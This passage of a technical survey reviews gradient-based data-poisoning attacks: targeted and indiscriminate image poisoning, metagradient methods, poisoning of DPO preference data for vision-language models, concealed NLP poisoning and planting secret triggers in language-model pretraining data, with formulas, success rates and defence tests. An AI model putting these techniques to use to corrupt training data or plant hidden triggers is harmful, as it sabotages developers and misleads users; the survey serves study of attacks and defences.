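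| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 67.03% | 68.09% | 81.87% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 48.41% | 16.53% | 56.16% |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 19.49 points on CIFAR-10. Much of this comes from the small ConvNet, and the average gain on the other three networks is 10.6 points. Plain gradient matching already did fairly well on those three, so having ten views instead of one may matter more than the choice of objective.

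Chen and colleagues argue that a longer poison gradient lowers the loss more on every view whose gradient points in roughly the same direction. This is correct to first order, but it is not specific to views, since a longer gradient would lower the loss just as much on the original photograph.

The experiments support this broader reading. On the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the attacker knows the exact target image, the product raised the attack's success rate from 45% to 52% on ResNet-18, from 36% to 42% on MobileNetV2 and from 8% to 20% on VGG11. It requires no extra gradients because it changes only the formula for comparing them.

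*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies gradient matching to networks that predict how an agent's surroundings will change. It argues instead that direction matters more than length, because length varies with batch size, model size and the scaling of the loss. Squared distance alone did badly on ImageNet and on the single-image benchmark, so length is probably useful only as a supplement to direction.

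### When retraining hurts

Chen and colleagues also retrained their surrogates on the poison, four times on CIFAR-10 and twice on the ImageNet subset. More retraining raised the attack's success rate for cars seen from new angles, but the computation required grew in proportion. On the single-image benchmark, retraining lowered the success rate with the product objective from 52% to 38% on ResNet-18, from 42% to 27% on MobileNetV2 and from 20% to 6% on VGG11.

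They don't explain this. One possibility is that a retrained surrogate already gives the single target the wrong label, so its target gradient is close to zero and provides little information about how to fool a different network. With many views, or many patched images, the surrogate would still label some correctly, which would keep the gradient informative. Retraining therefore does not fix drift in every case.

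Combining a new view with a new architecture is harder still, and the choice of surrogate makes a large difference. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded 90.13% of the time against ResNet-18 but only 17.18% against VGG11. Poison made on VGG11 succeeded 80.17% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 61.13% when using cosine similarity alone.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five household objects, such as a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. The attack succeeded on 54.92% of the held-out photographs, but the attacker had ten pictures from each scene, so this doesn't test backgrounds the attacker hasn't seen. In another test, the target was a whole species of bird, and the attacker had 20 pictures. With ResNet-18, the success rate on other pictures of the species was 71.24% using the product and 59.94% using cosine similarity alone.

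Simple image processing stopped the attack on the cars. When the victim compressed its training images as JPEGs, the attack's success rate fell from 90.13% to 0.07% and the model's accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Storing the images with fewer color levels reduced success to 2.48% and accuracy to 89.28%. The attacker had not prepared for either step, and the experiments with cropping and flipping in *Witches' Brew* suggest that an attacker who did could regain some of the lost success.

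## Attacks on overall accuracy: cheap objectives against exact metagradients

A targeted attack succeeds if the victim model misclassifies one image or a small family of images. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to spoil predictions on thousands of unseen images, while training on clean data keeps moving the model towards the right answers. MetaPoison raised the error by only a few percentage points when Huang and colleagues tried it on this task. Gradient alignment works much better when the training set contains no clean data.

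### Protecting a released dataset

That situation arises when the poisoner is the data's publisher. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) consider a social media company that shows its users' photographs publicly but doesn't want competitors to train on them. The company can alter every image slightly before releasing it.

Pointing the poison gradient away from the ordinary gradient would be awkward here, because a well-trained model has a gradient close to zero on its own training data. Fowl and colleagues use a reversed loss instead. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$ and the reversed loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is low when the model thinks the correct label unlikely. Differentiating both gives

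$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=-\frac{p}{1-p}\;\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p\big]$$

So for each image, the new gradient points exactly opposite to the ordinary one but has a different length. At $p=0.99$ it is 99 times as long, which makes up for the ordinary gradient being nearly zero on images the model classifies confidently.

The publisher trains one model on the clean data, computes the average gradient of the reversed loss, and adjusts all the images so that their ordinary training gradient has a high cosine similarity with this average gradient. The rest of the method follows *Witches' Brew*, including the random restarts and the allowance for data augmentation.

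On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 65.70% accuracy with clean images, 37.58% with a pixel limit of 8/255 and 27.49% with a limit of 16/255. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, Fowl and colleagues compared alignment with two alternatives:

| Change to the training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.16% |
| Random noise of the maximum size | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which tries to make training gradients vanish | 84.24% |
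| Gradient alignment | 36.83% |

This effect is far larger than any that the attacks in this section achieve with a few percent of the data. The publisher controls every image, so it can align the whole training gradient, as the proposition in *Witches' Brew* requires. Drift is still a problem because the competitor's model starts from different weights, but it evidently doesn't undo the effect.

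The protection depends on the competitor having no other source of images. A competitor who adds clean photographs from elsewhere puts the publisher in the position of an ordinary poisoner. Lu and colleagues also note that critics say such protection gives users a false sense of security.

### Choosing where training should end

If the attacker adds poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the clean ones, each has to outweigh about 33 clean examples. In *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) address this problem with a method they call gradient cancelling. They first pick a bad model, then look for poisoned examples that would make training stop at that model.

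To find a bad model, the attacker takes a copy of a trained one and changes its parameters directly to do as much damage as possible, within a limit on the size of the change. The attacker can't overwrite the victim's parameters this way, but can use the altered copy's parameters as the target that the poisoned data should move the victim toward.

Let $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ be the chosen model and $r$ the number of poisoned examples per clean example. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poi}}$ be the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at $\theta_{\text{bad}}$. The combined training loss is flat there only if

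$$g_{\text{clean}}+r\,g_{\text{poi}}=0$$

At $r=0.03$, the average poison gradient must therefore point directly against the clean one and be 33 times as long. The attacker tries to get close to this by minimizing half the squared length of the left side, which expands to

$$\tfrac12\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2+r\,g_{\text{clean}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}+\tfrac12 r^2\|g_{\text{poi}}\|^2$$

The first term is constant because the bad model stays fixed. The second is an inner product of gradients, as in the one-step attack, and the third keeps the poison gradient from growing longer than necessary. Each round of adjusting the poison takes about as much computation as in gradient alignment. The main difference from the one-step attack is that the attacker compares gradients at the intended end of training instead of at the model's current parameters.

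In the background section's model, the only parameter is a number θ, and the loss for each data point $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. If the clean points and the validation points both average 0, clean training ends at θ = 0, where the validation gradient is also 0. The one-step inner product is then 0 for every poison, so the attacker can't use it to choose one. An attacker who wants the model to end at θ = 1 can instead compute the clean gradient there, which is 1. With $r=0.03$, the poison gradient must be −33.3 to cancel it, so the attacker places the poisoned points at 34.3, which makes the average of the mixed data 1.

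Lu and colleagues ran both methods on a small linear regression problem. Gradient cancelling brought the model to the same chosen line at every budget, while gradient matching produced a different line for each one.

In a deep network, the victim may still settle at another of the many places where the training loss is flat.

### The minimum share of poison

In the one-number example, the attacker can use as little poison as desired by placing it far enough away. Classifiers are different, because an example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient.

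In logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the margin of an example is $m=y\,\theta^\top x$, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The inner product of an example's gradient $g$ with the parameters themselves is

$$\theta^\top g=-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is the rate at which the loss changes as all the parameters grow in proportion. A bad model gets many clean examples wrong, and growing would make it more confidently wrong, so the average over clean examples is usually positive. The poison has to balance this with a negative value. But the expression never falls below −0.278, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. However extreme the poisoned inputs are, the attacker therefore needs

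$$r\;\ge\;\frac{\theta_{\text{bad}}^\top\,g_{\text{clean}}}{0.278}$$

The attacker needs 1.12 poisoned examples for each clean one if the bad model gets every clean example wrong by a margin of 0.5, but only 0.09 if the margin is 0.05. Both models have an accuracy of zero, so the attacker does better to choose one that is wrong without being confident. With 3% poison on MNIST, halving the parameters of the bad logistic regression model increased the damage from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points.

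For a linear classifier with two classes and no limit on the inputs, this much poison is also sufficient. With more classes or a neural network, the corresponding amount is necessary but may not be sufficient. The proven bound for ten classes is about a quarter of the two-class value, but Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it matched their experimental results better. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that value is 1.29, which means more poison than clean data. They state that no attack could reach the chosen models with less poison, but their proof does not establish this.

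The bound applies to reaching one particular model, so an attacker can fall short of it and still do harm. With $r=0.03$, gradient cancelling lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points. Overwriting the parameters with the bad model's would have lowered it by 21.69 points.

### Total gradient descent ascent

The previous year, Lu and colleagues had tried to bring the learner's curvature into the attack. Their method, total gradient descent ascent, alternates between the two players in the bilevel problem. The learner takes 20 ordinary training steps on the current poison, and then the attacker changes the poison in the direction given by implicit differentiation:

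$$-M\,H^{-1}g_{\text{val}}$$

Unlike gradient alignment, this attack accounts for curvature, and it also accounts for some of the drift because the model keeps training on the poison. The attack applies the formula at the learner's current parameters, even if they aren't at a minimum of the training loss.

The attacker trains a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones, rather than adjusting images one at a time, so poisoning more images doesn't lengthen the attack.

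With 3% poison, total gradient descent ascent, a second-order attack, lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST by 1.11 points in 75 hours. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues had taken about three months to lower it by a tenth of a point. On CIFAR-10, total gradient descent ascent lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points in 162 hours on eight graphics processors. A version of MetaPoison adapted to the same framework lowered it by 2.05 points in 108 hours.

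Those results suggest that using curvature helps an attack more than unrolling a second step. But the 2022 experiments didn't include gradient matching, which Lu and colleagues added when they tested gradient cancelling. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed with 3% poison.

| Victim | Gradient cancelling | Gradient matching | Total gradient descent ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
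| Logistic regression, MNIST | 22.97 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 6.10 | 2.82 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 | 6.01 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 | 5.53 | 4.42 |

Gradient matching, which ignores curvature, did more damage than the second-order attack on all five victims, and did so again with 10% poison. The second-order attack did more damage only when there was as much poison as clean data, and then on three of the five. In that setting, it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 17.21 points, compared with 9.80 for gradient matching.

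Gradient cancelling did best everywhere, but its figures depend on images whose pixel values can lie outside the normal range, which ordinary image files couldn't store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean MNIST data, the accuracy losses fell to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional one. A defence called Sever, which discards training examples with unusual gradients, further reduced the losses for the two networks to 2.26 and 4.36 points.

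### A cheaper estimate of the curvature

Total gradient descent ascent may have done poorly because it estimated $H^{-1}g_{\text{val}}$ inaccurately. It computes this estimate with conjugate gradient, which needs many iterations when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and practitioners usually stop it early. Liao and colleagues replace conjugate gradient with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a method from neural-network training.

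KFAC treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer with $d_1\times d_2$ weights, the full table of curvatures has $(d_1d_2)^2$ entries. KFAC approximates it with two small matrices: $A$, which records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $B$, which does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If $V$ is the part of the validation gradient that belongs to this layer, arranged as a matrix, the approximate solution is

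$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, this approximation replaces a table of about 380 billion entries with two tables totaling 1.2 million entries. It ignores interactions between layers.

Liao and colleagues first measured the error of several estimates of the inverse Hessian in linear regression with 100 data points and 500 parameters. The relative error was 0.49 for the identity, which gradient alignment uses, 0.30 for three iterations of conjugate gradient, and 0.80 for the first few terms of the series that unrolling produces. A crude correction for curvature can therefore be less accurate than no correction. KFAC had an error of 0.0076, but it has an advantage in this test because it is exact for this kind of model apart from sampling noise.

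They then put KFAC into total gradient descent ascent and attacked three models with 3% poison. The table also includes BOME, which rewrites the bilevel problem as a single constrained problem and needs no second derivatives.

| Victim | Conjugate gradient | KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 points, 0.7 hours | 5.40 points, 0.4 hours | 2.22 points, 0.4 hours |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 points, 7.3 hours | 3.99 points, 3.2 hours | 1.63 points, 3.0 hours |
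| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points, 21.5 hours | 3.44 points, 6.2 hours | 2.15 points, 5.9 hours |

KFAC made the attack stronger and faster in every case. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the original attack had lowered a convolutional network's accuracy there by 4.29 points, about twice as much as in this rerun and more than the KFAC version did. But the set-ups weren't the same, as the two networks' accuracies before the attack were 69.44% and 64.30%.

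The poisoning test also has no version that uses the identity, so it doesn't measure what curvature adds to gradient alignment. The closest evidence in the paper comes from a harmless task, in which a learner identifies mislabeled training examples and gives them less weight. Liao and colleagues ran this task on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and compared KFAC with SAMA, a method that ignores curvature. On a question-classification dataset, KFAC reached 77.62% accuracy and SAMA reached 62.93% when only the last layer was trainable. The gap was smaller when all twelve layers were trainable, with KFAC at 63.67% and SAMA at 59.80%, and KFAC took nearly twice as long.

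Better curvature estimates matter less when an attack alters the whole dataset. Liao and colleagues changed every CIFAR-10 image by up to 25/255 per pixel, because most of the bilevel methods did little below that limit. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 78.23% accuracy when the attack used conjugate gradient and 42.33% when it used KFAC. Error minimization, a simple method that alters images so that a model can fit them easily without learning much, lowered accuracy to 32.71%. It took under half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for KFAC.

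### Recreating the training run

The main obstacle to exact metagradients is the memory needed to store every training state. Engstrom and colleagues avoid storing them all with an algorithm called REPLAY. If the batch order, data augmentation and all other random choices are fixed, the attacker can restart training from any saved state and recreate the states that follow exactly.

Saving every second state would halve the storage at the price of half a training run. REPLAY goes much further:

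1. It trains the model once, divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each.
2. It reruns the last segment, saving the starts of $k$ shorter segments within it.
3. It keeps dividing the last piece in this way until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory.
4. It differentiates backwards through those steps, deletes the states and moves to the piece before.

For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes about $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For the ResNet-18 from the background section, with its 20,000 steps, setting $k=28$ would mean storing about 84 sets of parameters, which take up less than 4 gigabytes instead of roughly 900. The attacker would go through the training run about four times.

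Differentiating through the training steps adds computation because it requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. It also needs higher numerical precision than much modern training uses. Engstrom and colleagues have nevertheless computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters.

### When an exact derivative misleads

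Even with REPLAY, Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker makes finite changes, and the final loss of a long training run can be a very jagged function of the data.

Suppose the damage from changing one pixel by $z$ is $z+0.01\sin(1000z)$. The damage grows steadily with $z$, apart from ripples of at most 0.01. But its exact derivative, $1+10\cos(1000z)$, ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for nearly half the values of $z$. An attacker who follows the exact derivative will often reduce the damage, and can avoid this by using a rough average slope instead.

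Engstrom and colleagues therefore change the training routine until it is "metasmooth", meaning that small changes to the data have a steady effect on the trained model. To measure this, they train the model three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. If the resulting parameters are $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$, the score is

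$$\sum_i w_i\;\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(1)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big)\;\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(1)}_i\big)$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for parameters that move further overall. The score is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction, and lower if some turn back.

For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, wider layers, batch normalization before the activation functions and a scaled-down final output all raised the smoothness score, with only a small loss of accuracy. The smoother the training routine, the more Engstrom and colleagues could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

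### Metagradients against gradient cancelling

The attack used metagradients to lower a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, with any images whose pixel values were in the normal range. The victim was a ResNet-9 trained with the smoother routine. In each round, the attacker trained a new model on the current poison, used REPLAY to compute the metagradient of its validation loss, and moved every poison pixel a small step in the direction expected to raise that loss.

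Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data. Gradient cancelling, with the same budget, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The attack doesn't depend on one particular training run. Each round used new random weights and a new shuffling of the data, so the reported accuracies come from models that were not used to compute the earlier metagradients. The attacker also effectively averages over many runs, as MetaPoison does with its 24 surrogates. Training lasted 12 passes through the data according to the main text, but 18 according to the appendix. With batches of 250 images, that is 1,920 or 2,880 steps, compared with the two that MetaPoison unrolls.

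A real attacker can't make the victim use a metasmooth routine, so Engstrom and colleagues put the finished poison into the training data of a corresponding standard network. That network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack kept about 70% of its strength, so only the attacker's own model needs to be smooth. But the standard network was closely related to that model. Gradient matching lost much of its strength when the victim had a different architecture, and this test doesn't show whether metagradient poison would too.

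It is harder to say how much of the 14-point fall comes from using the exact derivative. Gradient cancelling targets one bad model chosen in advance rather than approximating the metagradient. If the budget is too small to reach that model, even a perfect optimizer would fail. The experiment doesn't test an attack that uses gradient alignment, or one that differentiates through only the last few steps.

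The baseline, gradient cancelling, also did unusually badly. It had previously lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that images have valid pixel values. That probably explains much of it. But on MNIST, clipping reduced the attack's effect by only 40 to 50%, compared with a drop of more than 90% here, so the different network or the choice of bad model may also have contributed.

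The attacks may also have differed in whether they could change labels. Engstrom and colleagues let their method change the labels of the poisoned images as well as the pixels, whereas Lu and colleagues kept labels fixed in their own experiments with gradient cancelling. In the 2022 experiments, flipping 3% of the labels lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points, so wrong labels alone do little. They may do more when an attacker optimizes them together with the images.

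Engstrom and colleagues describe their attack as an order of magnitude stronger than earlier ones. That is true relative to gradient cancelling under these conditions, but the difference from gradient matching is smaller. Gradient matching removed 6.01 points of accuracy from a ResNet-18 with 3% poison. The metagradient attack did about 2.4 times as much damage, or 1.7 times as much against the standard network. These ratios are rough because the networks and training sets differed.

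A fairer test would change only how many training steps the attacker differentiates through, and keep the network, images, labels and number of rounds the same. Differentiating through the most steps might not work best. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they computed the effect of adding each example at step 2,800 of 3,125 rather than following its influence through the whole run. They chose that step because it made the training most metasmooth.

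## Language and vision-language models: alignment over many training steps

Gradient alignment should work best when the attacker knows the victim's initial weights and the victim doesn't train for long. Fine-tuning comes close to this. A company that adapts an openly available model starts from weights anyone can download and may train for only a few hundred steps.

One common kind of fine-tuning uses preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. For a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, the example also includes an image. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the better answer. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poison this data by altering only the images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. In one task, the attacker contributes altered photographs of Joe Biden and correctly marks "Biden" as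 a better answer than "Trump". After training on them, the model also answers "Biden" for most photographs of Donald Trump.

### The one-step objective

Let $T(\theta)$ be the preference margin: the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the attacker's answer, averaged over some photographs of the target. The scores are log-probabilities adjusted for answer length. A negative margin means the model scores the attacker's answer higher on average.

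Jian and Yang use the usual one-step approximation at the public weights $\theta_0$. They maximize the cosine similarity between $\nabla T$ and the poison gradient, with a small penalty on the size of the pixel changes.

They make about 1,100 poisoned pairs for each task and keep the ones whose gradients have the largest inner products with $\nabla T$. Selecting by inner product makes the attack depend on gradient length again, much as *Sleeper Agent* does by choosing images with long gradients.

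The DPO loss makes the poison weaken as training goes on. For one pair, let $m$ be how much the model's preference for the better answer has grown since fine-tuning began. The gradient of the loss is

$$-s\,\sigma(-s\,m)\,b$$

where $s$ is a positive constant, $b$ is the gradient of the difference between the answers' log-probabilities, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. At the start $m$ is zero for every pair, so all pairs have the same weight, $s/2$. The weight shrinks as the model learns a pair. Jian and Yang found that the inner products of the selected pairs were lower after training than before it.

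### A bound on drift

Most gradient-alignment papers say little about what happens after the first step. Jian and Yang derive a bound on the margin after $H$ steps of gradient descent. (Here $H$ is a number of steps, not the Hessian.) It uses five quantities:

- $T_0$ is the margin before fine-tuning.
- $A_0$ is the initial alignment, the inner product of $\nabla T$ with the gradient of the whole training loss at $\theta_0$.
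- $G$ is an upper limit on the length of the training gradient.
- $L_A$ limits how fast the alignment can change as the parameters move.
- $L_T$ limits how fast the margin's gradient can change.

Each step moves the parameters by at most $\beta G$, so after $h$ steps the alignment is still at least $A_0-L_AG\beta h$. Curvature of the margin can take back at most $\tfrac12L_TG^2\beta^2$ per step. Adding up all the steps gives

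$$T(\theta_H)\;\le\;T_0-H\beta\left(A_0-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[L_AG(H-1)+L_TG^2\big]\right)$$

The initial alignment helps the attacker by $H\beta A_0$, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. The drift penalty inside the parentheses also grows with $H$, so the total loss from drift grows with its square. The bound guarantees a negative margin if

$$A_0\;>\;\frac{T_0}{H\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2}\big[L_AG(H-1)+L_TG^2\big]$$

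Suppose $T_0=1$, $L_AG=2$, $L_TG^2=2$ and $\beta=0.01$. The condition becomes $A_0>100/H+0.01H$.

| Steps $H$ | To overcome the initial margin | Drift penalty | Required alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

The requirement is lowest at 100 steps, where the alignment must exceed 2. It rises for shorter runs because the model moves less and so is less able to change its preference, and for longer runs because the initial alignment becomes a less reliable predictor of how the model will move. An attacker with an alignment of 2.5 has a guarantee for runs between 50 and 200 steps.

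At 100 steps, changes in the alignment make up 0.99 of the penalty, and the curvature that the one-step expansion ignores makes up only 0.01. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 would shrink the curvature term further, making each Taylor expansion more accurate. But the victim would then need 1,000 steps to travel as far, the alignment could still drift over those steps, and the lowest requirement would still be 2.

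The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that the alignment falls as fast as it can at every step. If the alignment stayed at 0.5, below the required 2, the margin would still reach zero after a little over 200 steps. An attack can therefore succeed when the condition fails, so a defender can't use the threshold to show that a dataset is safe.

$A_0$ also includes the clean data. If $\rho$ is the number of poisoned pairs per clean pair, and $\psi_c$ and $\psi_p$ are the average inner products for the clean and poisoned pairs, then

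$$A_0=\frac{\psi_c+\rho\,\psi_p}{1+\rho}$$

If the clean data neither help nor hinder the attack, bringing $A_0$ to 2 requires an average inner product of 102 at 2% poison and 42 at 5%. *Witches' Brew* had the same gap between aligning the poison and aligning the whole training gradient, but Jian and Yang explicitly include the poison's share in their condition.

They don't estimate the constants for a real model, so nobody knows whether any of their attacks meets the condition. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but their victim models were trained on random batches with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step.

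### How well the altered images worked

The victim models were fine-tuned on 12,283 clean preference pairs plus the poison, in two passes with batches of 64, for about 400 updates. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Success is the share of 200 new, unaltered target photographs for which the model gives the attacker's answer.

| Pairs added to the clean data | Trump named as Biden, 2% poison | Red car called blue, 5% poison | Red traffic light called green, 2% poison |
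|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient alignment, pairs chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient alignment, best-scoring pairs | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Openly flipped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Gradient alignment accounts for nearly all of the effect, and selecting the best pairs adds six or seven points. The most useful comparison is with the last row, where the attacker uses pictures of the target itself and marks the wrong answer as better, which teaches the model the mistake directly. Slightly altered pictures of something else, with correct preferences, did about as well. The 2.5-point advantage over flipping that Jian and Yang point out on the car task is within the noise for 200 test photographs.

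The model still answered correctly for 86.0 to 97.8% of the pictures it was supposed to get right, such as those of Biden. In the traffic-light task, its scores on two general tests of visual question answering changed by less than a point.

On the car task, Jian and Yang also took one full gradient step and compared the change in the margin with the first-order prediction. The two agreed closely, so the Taylor error was small over one step. When they then trained for three passes, the margin stayed lowest with the best-scoring pairs and highest with the worst-scoring pairs, with random pairs in between. So the initial scores still ranked the poisons correctly hundreds of steps later, even if they couldn't predict the exact margin.

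In that experiment the average margin had only approached zero after two passes, yet the attack succeeds on about two thirds of test photographs in the same task, so it evidently does not need a negative average margin either. The model can prefer the wrong answer on many individual pictures even if the average is not negative. Also, the margin compares prepared answers, while in the test the model writes its own.

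Longer training did not remove the effect. With 8% poison and five passes through the data, success stayed stable on two tasks, and on the car task it declined moderately from its peak. But the poison stayed in the data throughout, so the model kept relearning it.

The attack was weaker when the attacker's starting weights differed from the learner's. Poison made on Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded 15 to 42% of the time against the 8B version, and 12.5 to 59% against two InternVL models, which come from a different developer. The same pairs with unaltered images succeeded at most 0.5% of the time.

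### Defences for preference data

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped preferences. Such methods address incorrect preference labels, but the labels in Jian and Yang's attack are correct.

Flipped preferences are also easier to analyze. If a pair's gradient is $-s\,\sigma(-sm)\,b$, flipping the pair changes it to $s\,\sigma(sm)\,b$. The difference is $s\,b$, because $\sigma(sm)+\sigma(-sm)=1$. In a log-linear model, $b$ doesn't depend on the parameters, so a flip adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies this case. The attacker looks for a small set of flips whose vectors add up to a desired change in the gradient, and the paper gives two conditions under which no set within the budget can succeed.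 The defender has no comparable guarantee against altered images in a deep network.

Jian and Yang tested two kinds of defence against their attack. The first changes the images before training. After random resizing or cropping, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time on the Biden task with 3% poison, and nearly as often on the traffic-light task with 4%. JPEG compression worked better. It kept the attack's success rate on the car task low even at larger budgets and raised the amount of poison needed for the traffic-light task, but the Biden attack remained strong at moderate budgets.

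These tests processed only the poisoned images. A real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned and would have to compress or crop all of them, so the reported accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reflect the full effect of the defence. The attacker also hadn't prepared for either kind of processing.

The second kind of defence looks for images with unusual features. Discarding 5% of the images at random would remove 5% of the poison on average. At that rate, the best filter removed 4.88% of the poison, and two others removed less than 0.5%. When 10% of the images were discarded, the best filter removed 12.93%.

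The worse-than-chance result suggests that the poisoned images looked more ordinary than the clean ones. One likely reason is repetition. The 614 poisoned pairs in the main car experiment came from at most 232 photographs, all of blue cars, so the images would form a tight cluster instead of standing apart. A search for suspicious clusters or a filter that compares gradients, such as EPIC, might therefore do better, but Jian and Yang tested neither.

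### Why words add a second approximation

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of an alignment objective shows which way to move an embedding, but almost no point in that direction corresponds to a token. The attacker also can't try every possible passage, because a passage of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136 can take about $10^{1201}$ forms.

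In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replaced tokens in the poisoned text one at a time. They unrolled one training step to get the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that text, and averaged the gradient over several models. They then scored every possible replacement by the estimated change in the loss, which is the dot product of the averaged gradient and the difference between the new and old embeddings.

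This is a second Taylor expansion, now in the text instead of the parameters, and the distance between two tokens isn't small. Suppose the loss as a function of a one-number embedding $e$ is $(e-1)^2$, the current token is at 0, and the possible replacements are at 1 and 3. The slope at 0 is −2, so the predicted changes are −2 and −6. The true changes are −1 and +3. The attacker who trusts the estimate picks the token that makes things worse. (In practice the attacker can check a few leading candidates, at the price of more computation.)

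Wallace and colleagues tried to make a sentiment classifier label any text mentioning a certain James Bond film as positive, without naming the film in the poisoned examples. With 50 such examples added to a training set of 67,439, the classifier mislabeled 49% of negative test sentences that mentioned the film. When the poisoned examples named the film, it mislabeled 100%. Concealment therefore made the attack less effective, but these results don't show how much of the difference came from errors in swapping tokens and how much from errors in the one-step approximation.

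Another approach is to optimize the embeddings freely and then find real tokens near them. In *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for a harmless purpose, to make small artificial training sets that stand in for real ones. Their method alternates between matching the gradient of the real data and moving the embeddings back to tokens that form readable text. They match gradients only at the pretrained weights, arguing that fine-tuning is short and its loss is smooth. They also prove that training on the synthetic text ends near the solution for the real data.

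Their experiments use classification, which is probably an easy case. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) explains that all examples of a class train the model towards the same token, so their gradients add up along a few directions that a handful of artificial examples can reproduce. The gradients of open-ended text don't add up this way. People who try to reconstruct private text from shared gradients face the same difficulty. *TIGER* (2026) observes that direct optimization often scales poorly to large language models and larger batches.

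### Winter Soldier: secrets in pretraining data

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, apply gradient matching to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. They present the method mainly as a way for dataset owners to detect whether someone has trained on their data. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens. Neither appears in the published data, but the owner adds other passages to it that should teach a model to complete the prompt with the response.

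The owner uses the objective from *Witches' Brew* but replaces the loss on a target image with the loss on the secret response, and computes the objective on a language model trained on clean data.

Bouaziz and colleagues give each position in a passage probabilities over the whole vocabulary and feed the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods work. At the end, the owner draws actual tokens from the probabilities.

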